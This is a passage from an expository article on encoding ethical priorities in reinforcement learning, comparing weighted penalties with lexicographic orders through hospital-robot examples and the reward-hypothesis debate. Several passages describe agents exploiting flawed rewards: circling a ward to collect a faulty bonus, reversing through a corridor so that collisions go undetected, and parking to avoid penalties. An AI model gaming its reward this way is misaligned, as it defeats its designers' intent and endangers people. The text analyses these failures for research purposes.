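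A reward of −1 for each collision doesn't have this weakness. But a designer might well penalise speeding by the square of the excess speed, so that large excesses count for much more than small ones. An agent that can choose its speed freely would then have a reason to speed slightly, however large the weight on the penalty.

### Rare harm

Suppose a shortcut earns the robot one extra delivery and causes a collision with probability $p$. Its expected score relative to the normal route is $1 - wp$, so the weight $w$ must exceed $1/p$ for the robot to prefer the normal route. That threshold is 100 if the shortcut causes a collision once in a hundred trips, and 10,000 if once in ten thousand.

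Each hospital therefore has a sufficient weight, but a weight that works in one may fail in another. A designer might choose 110 for a hospital where the collision rate is one in a hundred. In a second hospital, wider corridors make the shortcut safer and the rate is one in two hundred, so the shortcut scores $1 - 110/200 = 0.45$ and the robot takes it, violating the priority. No finite weight works in every possible hospital, because for any weight, some probability of harm is low enough to make the gamble worthwhile. Decision theorists call this property continuity. A strict priority rules out the shortcut at any rate above zero if the normal route is free of collisions.

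Testing doesn't solve this, because the designer needs a lower limit on the collision rate to set the weight, and no number of safe trips provides one above zero. A thousand trips without a collision suggest only that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent.

### Delayed harm and lasting gains

With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty for a violation 50 steps away is multiplied by $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$, so the weight must exceed about 194 to outweigh a gain of 1 now. With the civility game's discount factor of 0.7, the weight must exceed about 56 million.

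A discount factor closer to 1 reduces the effect of delay, but makes lasting gains worth more. Suppose the robot copies a nurse's door pass without permission. It commits one violation now and gains 1 at every step from then on, for a total of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The two cases move the required weight in opposite directions:

| Discount factor | Weight needed when a gain of 1 now leads to a violation 50 steps later | Weight needed when a violation now brings a gain of 1 at every step |
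|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 194 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.7 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1.05 | 1,000 |

Without discounting, the total gain from the copied pass in an endless episode would be infinite, and no weight would be enough. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) contains a small example of the same failure in an optimisation problem where one party sets terms and another responds. The original problem has exactly one solution. Replacing one of its constraints with a penalty leaves it with no solution at any weight, because the penalty for a violation is fixed while the gain from it has no limit.

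The designer could give the ethical reward its own discount factor, closer to 1 than the task's. The two rewards would then shrink at different rates, so their relative weight would change with every step. An ordinary MDP can represent this only if the state includes the time, which makes the learning problem larger.

Discounting can also distort the moral objective before any weight is applied. With a discount factor of 0.9, two collisions ten steps from now count as $2 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.70$, less than one collision today. If the robot must choose between them, the ethical-optimal policy accepts the two later collisions. Raising the weight only strengthens this preference, as does a strict lexicographic order over the same discounted totals.

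### What the convex-hull objection rules out

The best-known objection to weighted sums is that some reasonable policies are not best at any weight. Take three policies for the hospital robot:

| Policy | Individual value | Ethical value | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −10 | $10 - 10w$ |
| Medium | 3 | −4 | $3 - 4w$ |
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the hospital sets a minimum standard of −5. Fast fails it, and Medium makes more deliveries than Safe, so the hospital chooses Medium. A weighted sum can't select Medium at any fixed $w$, because Medium scores at least as high as Safe only if $w$ is at most 0.75, and at least as high as Fast only if $w$ is at least about 1.17.

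Medium is off the convex hull for the same reason as Hurried in the first hospital table. Following Fast on four days in ten and Safe on the other six would give one more delivery than Medium with the same number of collisions. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2017) proves in general that weighted sums cannot find points off the convex hull, and cites earlier proofs by Koski (1985) and Das and Dennis (1997).

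If the hospital gave morality strict priority, it would want Safe, and any weight above 1 leads to that choice. The objection therefore holds when a weight is used to enforce a minimum standard, but not when it is used to enforce a strict priority in a finite environment.

Even for minimum standards, the objection changes if the standard applies to the average and the robot may choose at random. A robot that tosses a coin each morning between Fast and Safe averages 5 deliveries and 5 collisions a day. It meets the standard and makes more deliveries than Medium, although it causes ten collisions on about half of its days. A weight still can't single out this mixture. At $w = 1$, Fast, Safe and every mixture of the two score 0, and at any other weight either Fast or Safe is strictly better than the mixture. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026)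 makes the same observation about straight Pareto fronts, where a weighted sum selects the points between the two ends at only one weight, and that weight selects all of them together.

Non-linear rules can select Medium. The best individual value in the table is 10 and the best ethical value is 0, so Fast falls short by 0 and 10, Medium by 7 and 4, and Safe by 10 and 0. Minimizing the larger shortfall selects Medium. *Trade-off invariance* discusses rules of this kind, which measure the distance from an ideal point. With these rules, the agent can no longer add up the score step by step, which is the main convenience of weighted sums. They also do not put ethics first.

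A fixed weight fails in the square-root example for a different reason. All the policies there are on the Pareto front, and no mixture of policies dominates any of them. But the curve of time saved against the size of the intrusion is vertical at zero. A finite weight corresponds to a line of finite slope, and no such line can touch the curve there without cutting through it. Optimisation theorists call a Pareto-optimal solution "proper" if the gain in one objective per unit lost in another has an upper limit. Never intruding is Pareto-optimal but not proper. Rentmeesters, Tsai and Lin, in *Theory of lexicographic multi-criteria optimization*, explain how lexicographic optimisation differs from optimisation restricted to proper Pareto optima. In this example, that restriction would exclude the policy that a strict priority requires.

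### Results from linear optimisation

Operations researchers studied the same question decades before it arose in machine ethics. They called a strict ranking of goals "preemptive" and a weighted sum "nonpreemptive". Sherali and Soyster (1983), in *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming*, proved that every linear lexicographic problem has a set of weights that gives exactly the same solutions. Sherali's *Equivalent weights for lexicographic multi-objective programs* described all the weights that work for such problems and gave two ways to construct them.

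In a linear problem, the objectives are weighted sums of the decision variables, and linear inequalities constrain those variables. The possible solutions form a region with flat sides and finitely many corners, which are analogous to the deterministic policies in a finite MDP. A finite discounted MDP can itself be rewritten as a linear problem whose variables are the discounted numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state. The older result therefore gives a second way to prove the theorem on a sufficient weight.

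The guarantee can fail outside linear problems. The square-root gain is one example, and Hajieghrary and colleagues note that the older literature already contained counterexamples where no finite weights work. They consider their own result on squared penalties similar, except that the penalty causes the failure rather than an unusual problem.

Even when suitable weights exist, finding them can take a long time, as Cococcioni, Pappalardo and Sergeyev (2018) point out in *Lexicographic multi-objective linear programming using grossone methodology*. They instead give the lower objectives infinitesimal weights, which are smaller than any positive real number and require a special form of arithmetic.

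*Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* gives an explicit bound for $k$ ranked objectives. It multiplies the last objective by 1, the one above it by $N$, the next by $N^2$ and so on, and shows that the weighted sum has the same solutions as the lexicographic order if

$$N \geq 3\,\Delta(A)\,\max_j \lVert c_j \rVert_1$$

Here $A$ is the matrix of constraint coefficients, and $\Delta(A)$ is the largest absolute determinant of any of its square submatrices. $\lVert c_j \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in objective $j$. All coefficients must be integers.

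The proof shows that from any solution not lexicographically best, at least one improving move belongs to a finite list of whole-number steps no larger than $\Delta(A)$. Because the coefficients are whole numbers, such a step gains at least 1 on the highest-priority objective it changes, and it loses at most $N/3$ on each lower one. The next objective down has a weight $N$ times smaller, so the loss there cancels at most a third of the gain, and the losses further down are even smaller. The step therefore improves the weighted sum as well as the lexicographic order.

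Earlier weights depended on the constants on the right-hand side of the constraints, but this bound doesn't. When a finite MDP is written as a linear problem, those constants describe where episodes start. One weight can therefore cover every starting position, whereas the weight of 7.1 in the civility game might not. But the transition probabilities and the discount factor are in $A$, so the bound doesn't carry over to a hospital with different collision rates. Very small probabilities also raise the bound. To turn a probability of one in a thousand into a whole number, the designer has to multiply the constraint by a thousand, which makes the determinants larger.

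The bound can be enormous. In the paper's application, $N$ is 2 raised to a power that grows with the size of the problem. The weights also multiply from rank to rank, so with five ranked objectives and $N = 1{,}000$, the top objective needs a weight of $10^{12}$.

Hajieghrary and colleagues tested how often weights computed for one moment of driving remain valid at another. They took 84 moments from recorded drives, usually 2.5 seconds apart, in 14 classes of traffic scenario. For each moment, they solved the exact priority order and tried to compute weights that would reproduce it. A weight computed for one moment was valid at another in 85 of 219 comparisons. In one episode sampled every tenth of a second, only 9 of 82 weights were still valid at the next sample. Weights tended to fail when the set of rules constraining the vehicle changed.

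The researchers also report that no class had a single weight that worked at all its sampled moments. This is weaker evidence against fixed weights than it seems, because with linear rules and proportional penalties, each moment has thresholds beyond which heavier and more widely spaced weights all work. For a finite number of moments, the designer could therefore use the highest thresholds. The failure probably comes from the cap of 100 million on each weight, numerical tolerances, or a small squared term the researchers added to help the solver. The result does show that a weight fitted closely to one situation transfers badly to others.

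The usual rule of thumb, to make each weight much larger than the one below, wasn't reliable either. The researchers' standard weights for safety, legality and comfort were 1,000, 100 and 10. But in two scenario classes, comfort took priority over the driving task only if its weight was at least about 89, so 10 was too small despite the wide gaps between the moral weights. Correcting the weights still made little clear difference to the simulated driving. The computed weights did better than the standard ones in five classes, worse in four and equally well in two.

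### Learning with a very large weight

A designer who doesn't know the threshold might simply choose a huge weight, but experiments offer little guidance on how this affects learning. Vishwanath and colleagues found that research teams in machine ethics rarely used the same test settings and generally compared their agents with agents that had no ethical component. Such comparisons can show that a penalty has an effect, but not how learning changes as the penalty grows.

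*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* trained an agent on a simplified version of Pac-Man in which eating ghosts earned points but broke a norm. A theorem prover checked the agent's actions against the norms, and the agent received a punishment for each violation. The paper reports that its approach works whatever the size of the punishment, and that a weighted sum and a lexicographic method produced the same policy. This fits the theory, because a lexicographic order doesn't depend on the scale of the ethical reward, and a weight can be adjusted to that scale. These results are mildly reassuring, but they come from one small game and provide little evidence about very large weights in environments where harm is rare.

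In the driving study, Hajieghrary and colleagues used weights of up to 100 million. The solver never failed, and it needed about as many iterations as with ordinary weights. It had a model of the vehicle and exact formulas for the penalties. A reinforcement learner has to estimate the same quantities from random experience, and a large weight also multiplies the randomness in those estimates.

The shortcut earns 1 per trip and causes a collision about once in a hundred trips. With a weight of 200 on collisions, the shortcut's average reward is $1 - 2 = -1$, so the robot should take the normal route, which scores 0. But 99 trips in a hundred return +1 and the other returns −199. The standard deviation is about 20, so the robot needs roughly 1,600 trips, and about 16 collisions, before the average is two standard errors below zero.

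A Q-learner with a constant learning rate of 0.1 may never settle. After a long run of safe trips, its estimate for the shortcut is close to 1. A collision lowers the estimate to −19. Each safe trip then closes a tenth of the gap to 1, so the estimate is positive again after 29 safe trips. Collisions are 100 trips apart on average, so the robot will usually return to the shortcut. Doubling the weight to 400 only raises the number of safe trips from 29 to 36. Reducing the learning rate helps far more, because the estimate then averages over many more trips.

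A large weight can also teach the agent to do nothing. Suppose the Careful robot makes six deliveries a shift, but the random moves it needs for exploration cause one collision every ten shifts. Its average score during training is $6 - 0.1w$. A robot that stays in an empty parking bay scores 0, so parking brings more reward during training when the weight is above 60. Q-learning can in principle avoid this, because it estimates the value of each action as if the agent will act optimally afterwards. Some other algorithms estimate the value of what the agent actually does, including its random moves, so they would correctly rate parking higher for as long as exploration continues. Reducing exploration over time removes the reason to park, but a robot that already stays parked gets little practice at driving carefully.

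Errors in the estimates can also hide the task reward. At a weight of 200, a 1 per cent error in the estimated penalty for a collision is as large as the reward for two deliveries. Neural networks routinely make errors of this size, so one may learn to avoid collisions long before it can tell a good delivery route from a poor one. At extreme weights, even the arithmetic fails. The crude bound for rare collisions gave a weight of 14 million, so two collisions carry a penalty of 28 million. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding one delivery to −28,000,000 gives −28,000,000 again, because the numbers it can represent at that size are 2 apart.

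### Errors in the ethical reward

A weight on the ethical reward also multiplies any errors in that reward. Suppose the robot's collision sensor wrongly registers a collision on one delivery in a hundred, when the robot has only brushed a curtain. Each harmless delivery then scores $1 - 0.01w$ on average. At a weight of 5, the fault lowers that average by only 0.05. Above a weight of 100, the average is negative, and the robot scores higher by making no deliveries.

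This is the same formula as for the shortcut with a real collision risk of one in a hundred. The robot receives the same rewards in both cases, so any weight high enough to make it refuse the real risk also makes it refuse the harmless work. The weight must be above 1,000 to protect against real risks of one in a thousand, but below 100 to keep the robot working despite the faulty sensor, so no weight meets both requirements. A strict lexicographic order is even more sensitive, since any rate of false alarms above zero keeps the robot parked.

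The weight also magnifies errors in the agent's favour. If a fault gives the robot a reward of 0.01 for helping a patient whenever it passes a bed, a weight of 5 makes each pass worth a twentieth of a delivery. A weight of 500 makes each pass worth five deliveries, which gives the robot an incentive to keep circling the ward.

Some errors do not grow with the weight, but a larger weight can't correct them either. If the sensor can't detect collisions behind the robot, the ethical reward for them is 0 at any weight. Suppose the robot can save time by reversing through a crowded corridor. Raising the weight makes reversing more attractive compared with driving forwards, because the penalty grows only for the collisions that the sensor detects.

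## Why one number cannot keep the whole ranking

Under the conditions of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' theorem, a large enough ethical weight makes the ethical-optimal policy the best one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that lexicographic objectives are "unscalarizable", meaning that no single reward can express them, even in finite environments. The two results are compatible because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' theorem concerns only which policy is best, while Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly.

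### When one reward can reproduce a ranking

Skalse and Abate consider a multi-objective MDP and any rule that ranks its policies by their expected total for each reward. They call the problem scalarisable if some single reward, in the same environment and with the same discount factor, ranks all policies in the same order as the rule. This reward must be Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state and action.

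Their theorem says that if any such reward exists, a weighted sum of the original rewards also works:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i R_i(s,a)$$

A designer who has ruled out weighted sums therefore has no reason to look for a cleverer formula.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected total reward depends only on how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying these visit counts by the rewards and adding the results gives the total, so every expected total is a linear function of the counts. Two policies that tie on all the original rewards must also tie on the single reward, because the rule depends only on the original totals. A linear function that gives two policies equal values whenever several other linear functions all do must be a weighted sum of those functions, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the order.

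Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi showed that if a group's utility is the same for any two lotteries that give each member the same expected utility, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. He assumed finitely many outcomes and considered every lottery over them. Extending the result to reinforcement learning required a separate proof because a learning environment can produce infinitely many trajectories, and its policies can bring about only some of the lotteries over them.

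A corollary of the theorem is that no single reward reproduces the lexicographic order if at least two of the original rewards are nontrivial and neither equivalent nor opposite to each other. A reward is trivial if all policies earn the same on it. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, and opposite if they rank them in reverse order.

The exceptions are cases where one of the two rewards is enough to rank every policy. If the hospital corridors are empty and no policy can cause a collision, the ethical reward is trivial and deliveries alone determine the ranking. If every delivery causes exactly one collision, the rewards are opposite, and policies that tie on collisions also tie on deliveries, so ranking by collisions alone gives the full lexicographic order.

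In all other cases the problem comes from ties. A single reward that reproduces the order can never prefer a policy that the ethical reward ranks lower. Skalse and other co-authors had already proved that if two non-trivial rewards never disagree in this way, they rank all policies identically. The single reward must therefore tie any two policies that the ethical reward ties, so it can't favour the one with more deliveries.

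### The misranked pairs

Suppose the ethical reward has a weight of 1,000 and the task reward a weight of 1, and one policy scores 0.0001 lower than another on the ethical reward but 1 higher on the task reward. The weighted sum subtracts 0.1 and adds 1, so the ethically worse policy comes out ahead by 0.9, whereas a strict ethical priority would rank it lower.

Such pairs exist at every weight, because the robot can mix policies. Careful makes six deliveries a shift without a collision, and Brisk makes nine with one collision. Suppose the Relaxed robot follows Careful in five shifts out of six, chosen at random, and stays parked in the other. Two other robots follow Careful except on rare, randomly chosen shifts, when they follow Brisk.

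| Policy | Deliveries | Collisions | Score at $w = 1{,}000$ | Score at $w = 100{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Relaxed | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Brisk once in 10,000 shifts | 6.0003 | 0.0001 | 5.9003 | −3.9997 |
| Brisk once in 10 million shifts | 6.0000003 | 0.0000001 | 5.9999 | 5.99 |

Relaxed harms nobody, so it should rank above both robots that sometimes follow Brisk. At a weight of 1,000, it ranks below both. A weight of 100,000 corrects only one of these errors. In general, a robot that follows Brisk with probability $p$ wrongly ranks above Relaxed whenever $p < 1/(w-3)$, and some probabilities fall below that limit at every finite weight. Careful still has the highest score in both columns, as the theorem on a sufficient weight requires.

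The errors affect only pairs of policies that are ethically close. The hospital policies and their mixtures differ by at most 14 deliveries, so a weight of 1,000 correctly orders any two that differ by more than 0.014 collisions per shift, or about one collision in 70 shifts. Without random mixing, any weight above 9 ranks the five original policies correctly. Skalse and Abate agree that a weighted sum can approximate a lexicographic order, but note that the designer needs to know each reward's maximum in advance. They do not say how large the loss from such an approximation could be.

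Skalse and Abate show that a single reward also cannot reproduce a ranking of policies by their lowest reward, unless the same reward is always the lowest. Nor can it generally reproduce a ranking that sets a minimum for one reward and uses the other to decide among the policies that meet it. The exceptions are when every policy meets the minimum, when none exceeds it, or when the two rewards are equivalent.

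### Why the lower ranks matter

Skalse and Abate want the full order because training usually ends with an imperfect policy. In robotics, for example, finding the best policy is rarely feasible, so the reward should correctly rank the policies that the algorithm might produce. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) uses the same standard for much the same reason. It compares 17 ways of specifying an objective and argues that none can both express everything the others can and be straightforward to optimise with current techniques.

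If a score ranks policies in the correct order, a higher score is always a real improvement, although the order doesn't determine where an imperfect learner will stop. A weight of 1,000 doesn't keep that order. With it, a robot that follows Brisk on one shift in 10,000 and Relaxed on the rest scores higher than a robot that always follows Relaxed, even though it is ethically worse.

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes a similar problem without a moral dimension. Its search agents earn a score between 0 and 1 for their answer, plus a bonus of up to 0.25 for progress in retrieving information. With a bonus this small, a fully correct answer always outranks a fully wrong one, but partly correct answers can switch order. An answer that scores 0.5 with the full bonus gets 0.75 and beats one that scores 0.6 with no bonus. Before choosing this size, the researchers tried several bonus sizes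 on saved attempts and counted how often the order reversed among 2,617 pairs of answers with different scores.

If only the best policy matters, the problem almost disappears. A designer can make any policy with one fixed action per state optimal by assigning a reward of 0 to the policy's action in each state and −1 to every other action. Skalse and Abate mention this result and consider the question trivial under that definition. The construction has little practical use because the designer must already know the right action in every state, whereas ethical embedding starts from two rewards instead of a finished policy.

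A single reward cannot express some tasks, even when the designer cares only about which policies are optimal. If two actions in a state are both optimal, any random choice between them is optimal too. Skalse and Abate note that no reward can therefore make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

Abel and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions, in which the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state. A single reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal must make both actions optimal in both states, so taking the same action everywhere is also optimal. Several rewards with minimum totals can express this task. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) uses two rewards, which give 1 and −1 whenever the agent takes the second action. With a discount factor of 0.9, an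 agent that always takes that action gets totals of 10 and −10, and one that never takes it gets 0 on both. Requiring at least 2 on the first reward and at least −8 on the second excludes these two policies and leaves the two acceptable ones.

Miura proved that this works for any set of acceptable policies that each take one fixed action per state, as long as no acceptable policy has the same visit counts as an unacceptable one. But his limits only sort policies into acceptable and unacceptable, whereas a lexicographic order ranks the policies within each group.

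### What continuity requires

Decision theory has an older explanation for the failure of a single number. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern asked when a person's preferences between lotteries are equivalent to maximising the expected value of one number, called utility. A lottery here is any set of outcomes with probabilities, such as what a policy might bring about in a shift. Their theorem requires four axioms:

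- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: the preference between A and B stays the same if both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third lottery C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

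A suitable utility exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all four axioms. It is unique except for its zero point and unit, as with temperature scales. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a machine-checked proof. It describes independence as often the most controversial axiom, because experiments such as the Allais paradox suggest that people sometimes violate it. A strict moral priority satisfies independence but violates continuity.

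Let A be a shift with ten deliveries, B a shift with six and C a shift with a collision and no deliveries. If a collision counts as much as 1,000 deliveries, the robot is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability $p$ and C otherwise when

$$10p - 1{,}000(1-p) = 6$$

This gives $p \approx 0.996$. The robot would accept a collision risk of just under 0.4 per cent for the chance of four more deliveries. A strict priority has no break-even point, because the gamble is better than B when the risk is zero and worse at any risk above zero.

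Without continuity, the other three axioms (completeness, transitivity and independence) still imply that each lottery has a vector of expected utilities and that the person compares these vectors lexicographically. This is Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem, as stated in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025). Ordinary expected utility is the case where the vector has only one entry. If someone's preferences satisfy the three axioms but no single utility represents them, those preferences must therefore contain a strict priority.

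Different vectors can produce the same ranking, because adding any multiple of a higher-priority entry to a lower-priority one leaves the order of policies unchanged. For example, a designer could replace "deliveries" in second place with "deliveries minus five times collisions". The second entry counts only when two policies tie on collisions, and then the change subtracts the same amount from both.

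### No number at all

Skalse and Abate's theorem rules out representing the whole ranking by the expected total of a Markov reward. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no real-valued function of any kind can represent a lexicographic order on a continuum. The hospital's mixed policies show why.

Suppose some function assigned every value vector a number and preserved the lexicographic order. For each average number of collisions between 0 and 4, the robot can make different average numbers of deliveries. At one collision, for example, Brisk makes nine deliveries, while a robot that follows Reckless a quarter of the time and otherwise stays parked makes 3.5. The function has to assign these two vectors different numbers, so there is a gap between the numbers. Gaps for different collision averages can't overlap, because a policy with fewer collisions always ranks higher.

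Every gap contains at least one fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers. Each collision rate between 0 and 4 would therefore have a different fraction. But that range contains more real numbers than there are fractions, so the function can't exist.

Computers store probabilities with limited precision, so a real robot has only finitely many policies and Debreu's argument doesn't strictly apply. If the robot could mix the five hospital policies only in steps of one billionth, a weight above 14 billion would order all the mixtures correctly. But a weight that large would cause the same learning problems as very large penalties.

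### A reward that puts safety first

Hausner's theorem doesn't say how many entries the vector needs. Shakerinava and colleagues found a simple condition under which two are enough. They single out an unsafe outcome, written $o^\dagger$, and add an axiom they call Safety First. For all lotteries $p$ and $q$ over safe outcomes, and any probability $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \;\prec\; q$$

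In words, even the worst safe prospect is better than the best prospect with any chance of the unsafe outcome. They keep continuity for choices among safe outcomes, so the robot can still trade speed against battery use. If a lottery is safe with probability $\alpha$ and its safe part has an ordinary expected utility of $u'$, its utility is

$$\left(-(1-\alpha),\; \alpha u'\right)$$

The first entry is minus the probability of disaster. The second decides only between lotteries with equal probabilities of disaster.

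To apply this to a sequence of events, they assume that past events don't affect preferences about what happens next. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the entries for the rest of the episode. A safe event with task reward $r$ and discount multiplier $\gamma$ then changes the utility to

$$\left(u_1,\; (1+u_1)\,r + \gamma u_2\right)$$

An unsafe event ends the sequence with a utility of $(-1, 0)$. Suppose the robot safely completes a delivery worth 1 and then starts another, also worth 1, that carries a 10 per cent risk of an unsafe event. Without discounting, the utility is $(-0.1,\; 0.9 + 0.9) = (-0.1,\; 1.8)$. Although the robot has already made the first delivery, it counts as only 0.9 because a later unsafe event would cancel its value.

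All disasters count the same in this model, however many people they harm. Suppose the unsafe outcome is a shift with at least one collision. Brisk causes one collision in every shift, while Erratic causes ten in one shift out of ten and none in the others. Both average one collision per shift, but Erratic ranks higher because its first entry is −0.1 and Brisk's is −1. The axiom therefore suits a single catastrophe better than harms that vary in size.

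Shakerinava and colleagues also proved that finite lexicographic MDPs, like ordinary finite MDPs, have at least one policy that takes a fixed action in each state and is optimal from every starting state. The agent can find such a policy by picking the lexicographically best action in each state, according to the vectors of optimal values.

Constrained MDPs lack this property. If the limit is an average of half a collision per shift, the best policy chooses between Careful and Brisk at random with equal probability, and averages 7.5 deliveries. Without randomising, the best of the five hospital policies that stays within the limit is Careful, which makes six. The best policy can also depend on where episodes start, because the limit applies to an average over starting states. An agent gets the most reward by using its allowed violations where they add the most, and that changes with the mix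 of starting states.

The difference comes from independence. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* uses a small example to show that constrained MDPs violate both independence and continuity. The hospital robot illustrates the same point. With a limit of one collision per shift on average, Careful ranks above Hurried, which makes 11 deliveries but causes three collisions. Now suppose the robot stays parked in two shifts out of three and follows one of these policies in the third. Hurried then averages 3.67 deliveries and one collision per shift, which the limit allows, while Careful averages two deliveries. Hurried now ranks above Careful, although both policies were mixed with the same alternative in the same proportion.

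The proof about optimal policies assumes that every entry of the vector has a discount multiplier below 1. But in Safety First, the probability of disaster carries over from step to step with a multiplier of exactly 1, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover the two-entry reward that motivates the paper. For episodes with a fixed number of steps, one can avoid this problem by adding the number of remaining steps to the state and working backwards from the last step.

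Shakerinava and colleagues concede that a single reward may be enough for a specific task in a known, fixed environment, but they are interested in rewards that a designer can specify without knowing the environment. Skalse and Abate make a similar distinction for what they call modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. One example is an instruction that a robot must always be able to stop before it reaches a person. In any one building, some reward expresses this instruction, but no single reward does so in every possible building. Likewise, no single ethical weight works in every environment, even if one can be found for each.

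### The dispute over the reward hypothesis

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one reward. It seems to fail if strict priorities count as goals. Researchers disagree about whether they do, and some of the best-known contributions to the debate address different claims.

Sutton also co-wrote *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which proposes that reward maximisation can account for intelligence and its associated abilities, such as perception, learning and language. According to the paper, a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. Silver and colleagues regard methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases, and expect a solution to the general problem of maximising cumulative reward to cover those cases too.

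In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) counter that methods for several rewards are more general, because they can also handle a single reward, while methods for a single reward cannot handle several. They cite the policies that no weighted sum can select and the lexicographic orders that no single number can represent. They also argue that an agent with separate estimates for each reward can adapt almost at once when its priorities change, whereas an agent that has only seen the combined reward has to learn again.

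Vamplew and colleagues are right that vectors are the more general model, but that doesn't show that intelligence needs them. Their evidence that it does is mostly biological. Animals have separate drives, such as hunger and pain, which operate on different time scales. But they accept that evolution optimises only for reproductive fitness, so a defender of Silver and colleagues could reply that a single objective produced all these drives. That reply doesn't address their further argument that, even if a single reward could produce general intelligence, it would be undesirable because it makes unsafe or unethical behaviour more likely.

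Vamplew and colleagues ask whether an agent can maximise its true utility, so a lexicographic preference counts as a counterexample for them. It wouldn't refute Silver and colleagues, whose claim is about abilities. Refuting that claim would presumably require an intelligent ability that no reward-maximising agent could develop in any environment.

Silver and colleagues' remark about risk is more open to challenge. Skalse and Abate proved that if two rewards rank all possible trajectories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then their totals can differ only by a constant and a change of unit. The standard risk-averse utilities, which count each further unit of reward for less, therefore cannot be the total of any Markov reward. Silver and colleagues could answer that the agent's state might include the reward collected so far.

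In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Michael Bowling and his co-authors state exactly what the hypothesis requires. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, which are sequences of an agent's observations and actions. They proved that a Markov reward can express such a preference if and only if the preference satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth, called temporal γ-indifference. Under the fifth, putting the same event before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that event.

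The four older axioms are enough for a single reward if the reward may depend on the whole history. The designer can then set each reward equal to the change in utility since the previous step. With the fifth axiom, the designer can calculate the reward from the latest step alone.

The counterexamples break different axioms. Abel and colleagues' task with a different action in each state breaks only the fifth axiom, as do many risk-averse utilities. A state that records what the agent needs to remember solves both problems. A strict moral priority breaks continuity, and more memory can't fix that, because no single utility gives the right order even over complete histories. Constrained MDPs break independence as well, so memory can't fix them either.

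A strict priority therefore doesn't contradict Bowling and his co-authors' theorem, because it fails one of the theorem's five axioms. A counterexample would have to satisfy all five and still have no reward that represents it, and the proof excludes that. Critics could object that this protects the hypothesis by excluding inconvenient goals, but Bowling and his co-authors claim only to specify what the hypothesis requires, and they openly discuss constrained and multi-objective problems as cases that violate at least one of those requirements.

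Researchers still disagree about whether the axioms belong in the definition of a goal. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat them as one choice among several, although Abel co-authored the theorem. They compare rewards to expressions in a language, which get their meaning from the preferences they stand for, and they compare choosing axioms to a logician's decision to accept or reject a rule such as the law of excluded middle. Researchers are also still revising the axioms. For example, *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the independence axiom only to chance in the environment and not to the agent's own random choices.

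## Learning a lexicographic order directly

An agent can follow a strict priority without an ethical weight if it keeps a separate estimate for each reward. In every state, it compares actions on the ethical reward first and uses the individual reward only to choose among actions that tie. No single reward can reproduce a lexicographic order over all policies, but an agent that compares actions this way doesn't have to combine its rewards. The agent needs a rule for what counts as a tie, because estimates from random experience are rarely exactly equal.

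### Caps and slack

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, adapted Q-learning to ranked rewards. Their example is a hungry donkey halfway between two plates of food. If it goes to one plate, somebody may steal the other, but if it refuses to risk either plate, it starves. They suggest that the donkey should eat enough to survive and, subject to that, lose as few plates as possible. They point out that a lower-ranked reward matters only if several policies tie for best on the first reward. They therefore cap the donkey's expected food at the amount it needs, so that all policies that provide enough food tie and the number of stolen plates decides between them.

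The agent keeps a table of estimates for each reward and updates the first table as in ordinary Q-learning. When it updates the second table, it considers only next actions that are best on the first reward. Otherwise the second table would count rewards from actions that the agent will never take because they are not best on the first reward.

Gábor and colleagues tested the idea on tic-tac-toe, using a related algorithm that also learns a model of the game. The first reward was for winning or drawing, and the second was for finishing quickly. Against opponents that played partly or entirely at random, the agent with two rewards avoided defeat in 96 to 100 per cent of the possible endings, compared with 74 to 76 per cent for an agent with only the first reward. But the advantage came from exploration. The two-reward agent initially estimated that every option would end the game in zero further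 moves, so untried moves looked fast and it tried them. When the researchers added random exploration to the single-reward agent, it did about as well.

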